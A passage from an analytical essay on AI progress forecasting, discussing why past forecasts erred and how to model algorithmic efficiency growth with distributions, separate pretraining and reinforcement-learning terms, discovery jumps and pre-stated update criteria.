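Secrecy contributed most to the surprise of November 2026. Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising at the faster pace since October 2025, ten months before the August forecast, but the public could not see the newest models or how much compute they had used. With regular disclosure of those figures, forecasters would have had warning of the acceleration months earlier, although they still would not have known how much of it AI had caused.

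Cotra's error had little to do with secrecy. Many of the language models that Ho and colleagues later analysed were public by 2020, but nobody had yet done the analysis. A rougher analysis at the time might have found the faster rate, and would at least have shown that a single study of image classifiers was a weak basis for a forecast to 2100.

Forecasters are less to blame for failing to foresee discoveries. Nobody in 2020 could have predicted that reasoning models would arrive in 2024. Astral Codex Ten doubts that such discoveries explain much of Cotra's error, because their effect was probably small on a scale that covers twelve powers of ten. They matter far more to a forecast for the next two years. In December 2025, Kokotajlo suspected that progress had been faster since 2024 because of a rapid increase in reinforcement learning, which could not last once it took up most of the training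 compute. He thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. His reasoning was sensible, but Anthropic's pace had doubled by October 2026.

The base period can affect a forecast as much as any discovery. Kokotajlo tried a purely exponential trend in task lengths in the AI Futures Model. Automated coding arrived in 2034 with the long-run trend, and in 2030 with the doubling time of about four months seen since reasoning models appeared. METR's figure for Anthropic also depends on its base period.

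Changes in definition caused some of the apparent errors. A forecast that pretraining efficiency would grow 3x a year could be correct even if the compute needed for a given benchmark score fell 20x a year. In the forum debate with Shah about the 60x estimate, one participant admitted using the pretraining figure for both measures.

### Forecasting with more than one rate

Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety group Apollo Research criticised Cotra's report for treating algorithmic efficiency as a single fixed value instead of a distribution that changes over time. As a result, the report gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecasts. Ho and colleagues pooled several formulas and published a 90% interval for efficiency growth of 1.4x to 133x a year. In the example with a 10,000-fold gap and compute growing 2.5x a year, that interval alone puts the date between 1.6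 and 7.4 years away. Forecasters may have good reasons to use a narrower interval, but they should state them.

Forecasts need separate terms for pretraining and post-training because the two can slow down at different times. Suppose reinforcement learning takes 10% of a company's training compute and grows tenfold a year while pretraining compute grows 2.5x. After two years, reinforcement learning takes 64% of the total, and from then on it can't grow much faster than the company's total training compute. A forecast that fits a single growth rate to those two years would treat a temporary boost as permanent.

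Forecasts need to allow explicitly for jumps from large discoveries. Suppose efficiency grows steadily by 2.5x a year and each year also brings a 20% chance of a discovery worth another 10x. The long-run average is about 4x a year, which extrapolates to 62x over three years, but the two most likely outcomes are far from that figure. There is a 51% chance of no discovery, which gives a 16x gain, and a 38% chance of exactly one, which gives 156x.

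Forecasters can also say in advance what would change their minds. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that AI revenue growth of 4x or more in 2026 would shorten his forecast and growth of 2x or less would lengthen it. He also planned to revise the model once there was a reliable trend in how much AI speeds up coding. Revenue later overtook the *AI 2027* prediction, according to the discussion on Second Thoughts, and coding speedup became the preferred measure in the August model. Similarly, a forecaster who assumes that pretraining efficiency grows 3x a year could commit to raising that rate if a company shows that its newest recipe matches last year's with a tenth of the compute.

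Greenblatt also raised the probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30% in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, on software engineering (SWE). The same piece predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed half the time on easily checked programming tasks that take people years or even decades. Those tasks are narrower than AI research, but the deadline is weeks away, so the prediction will test part of the reasoning behind the revision long before 2028.
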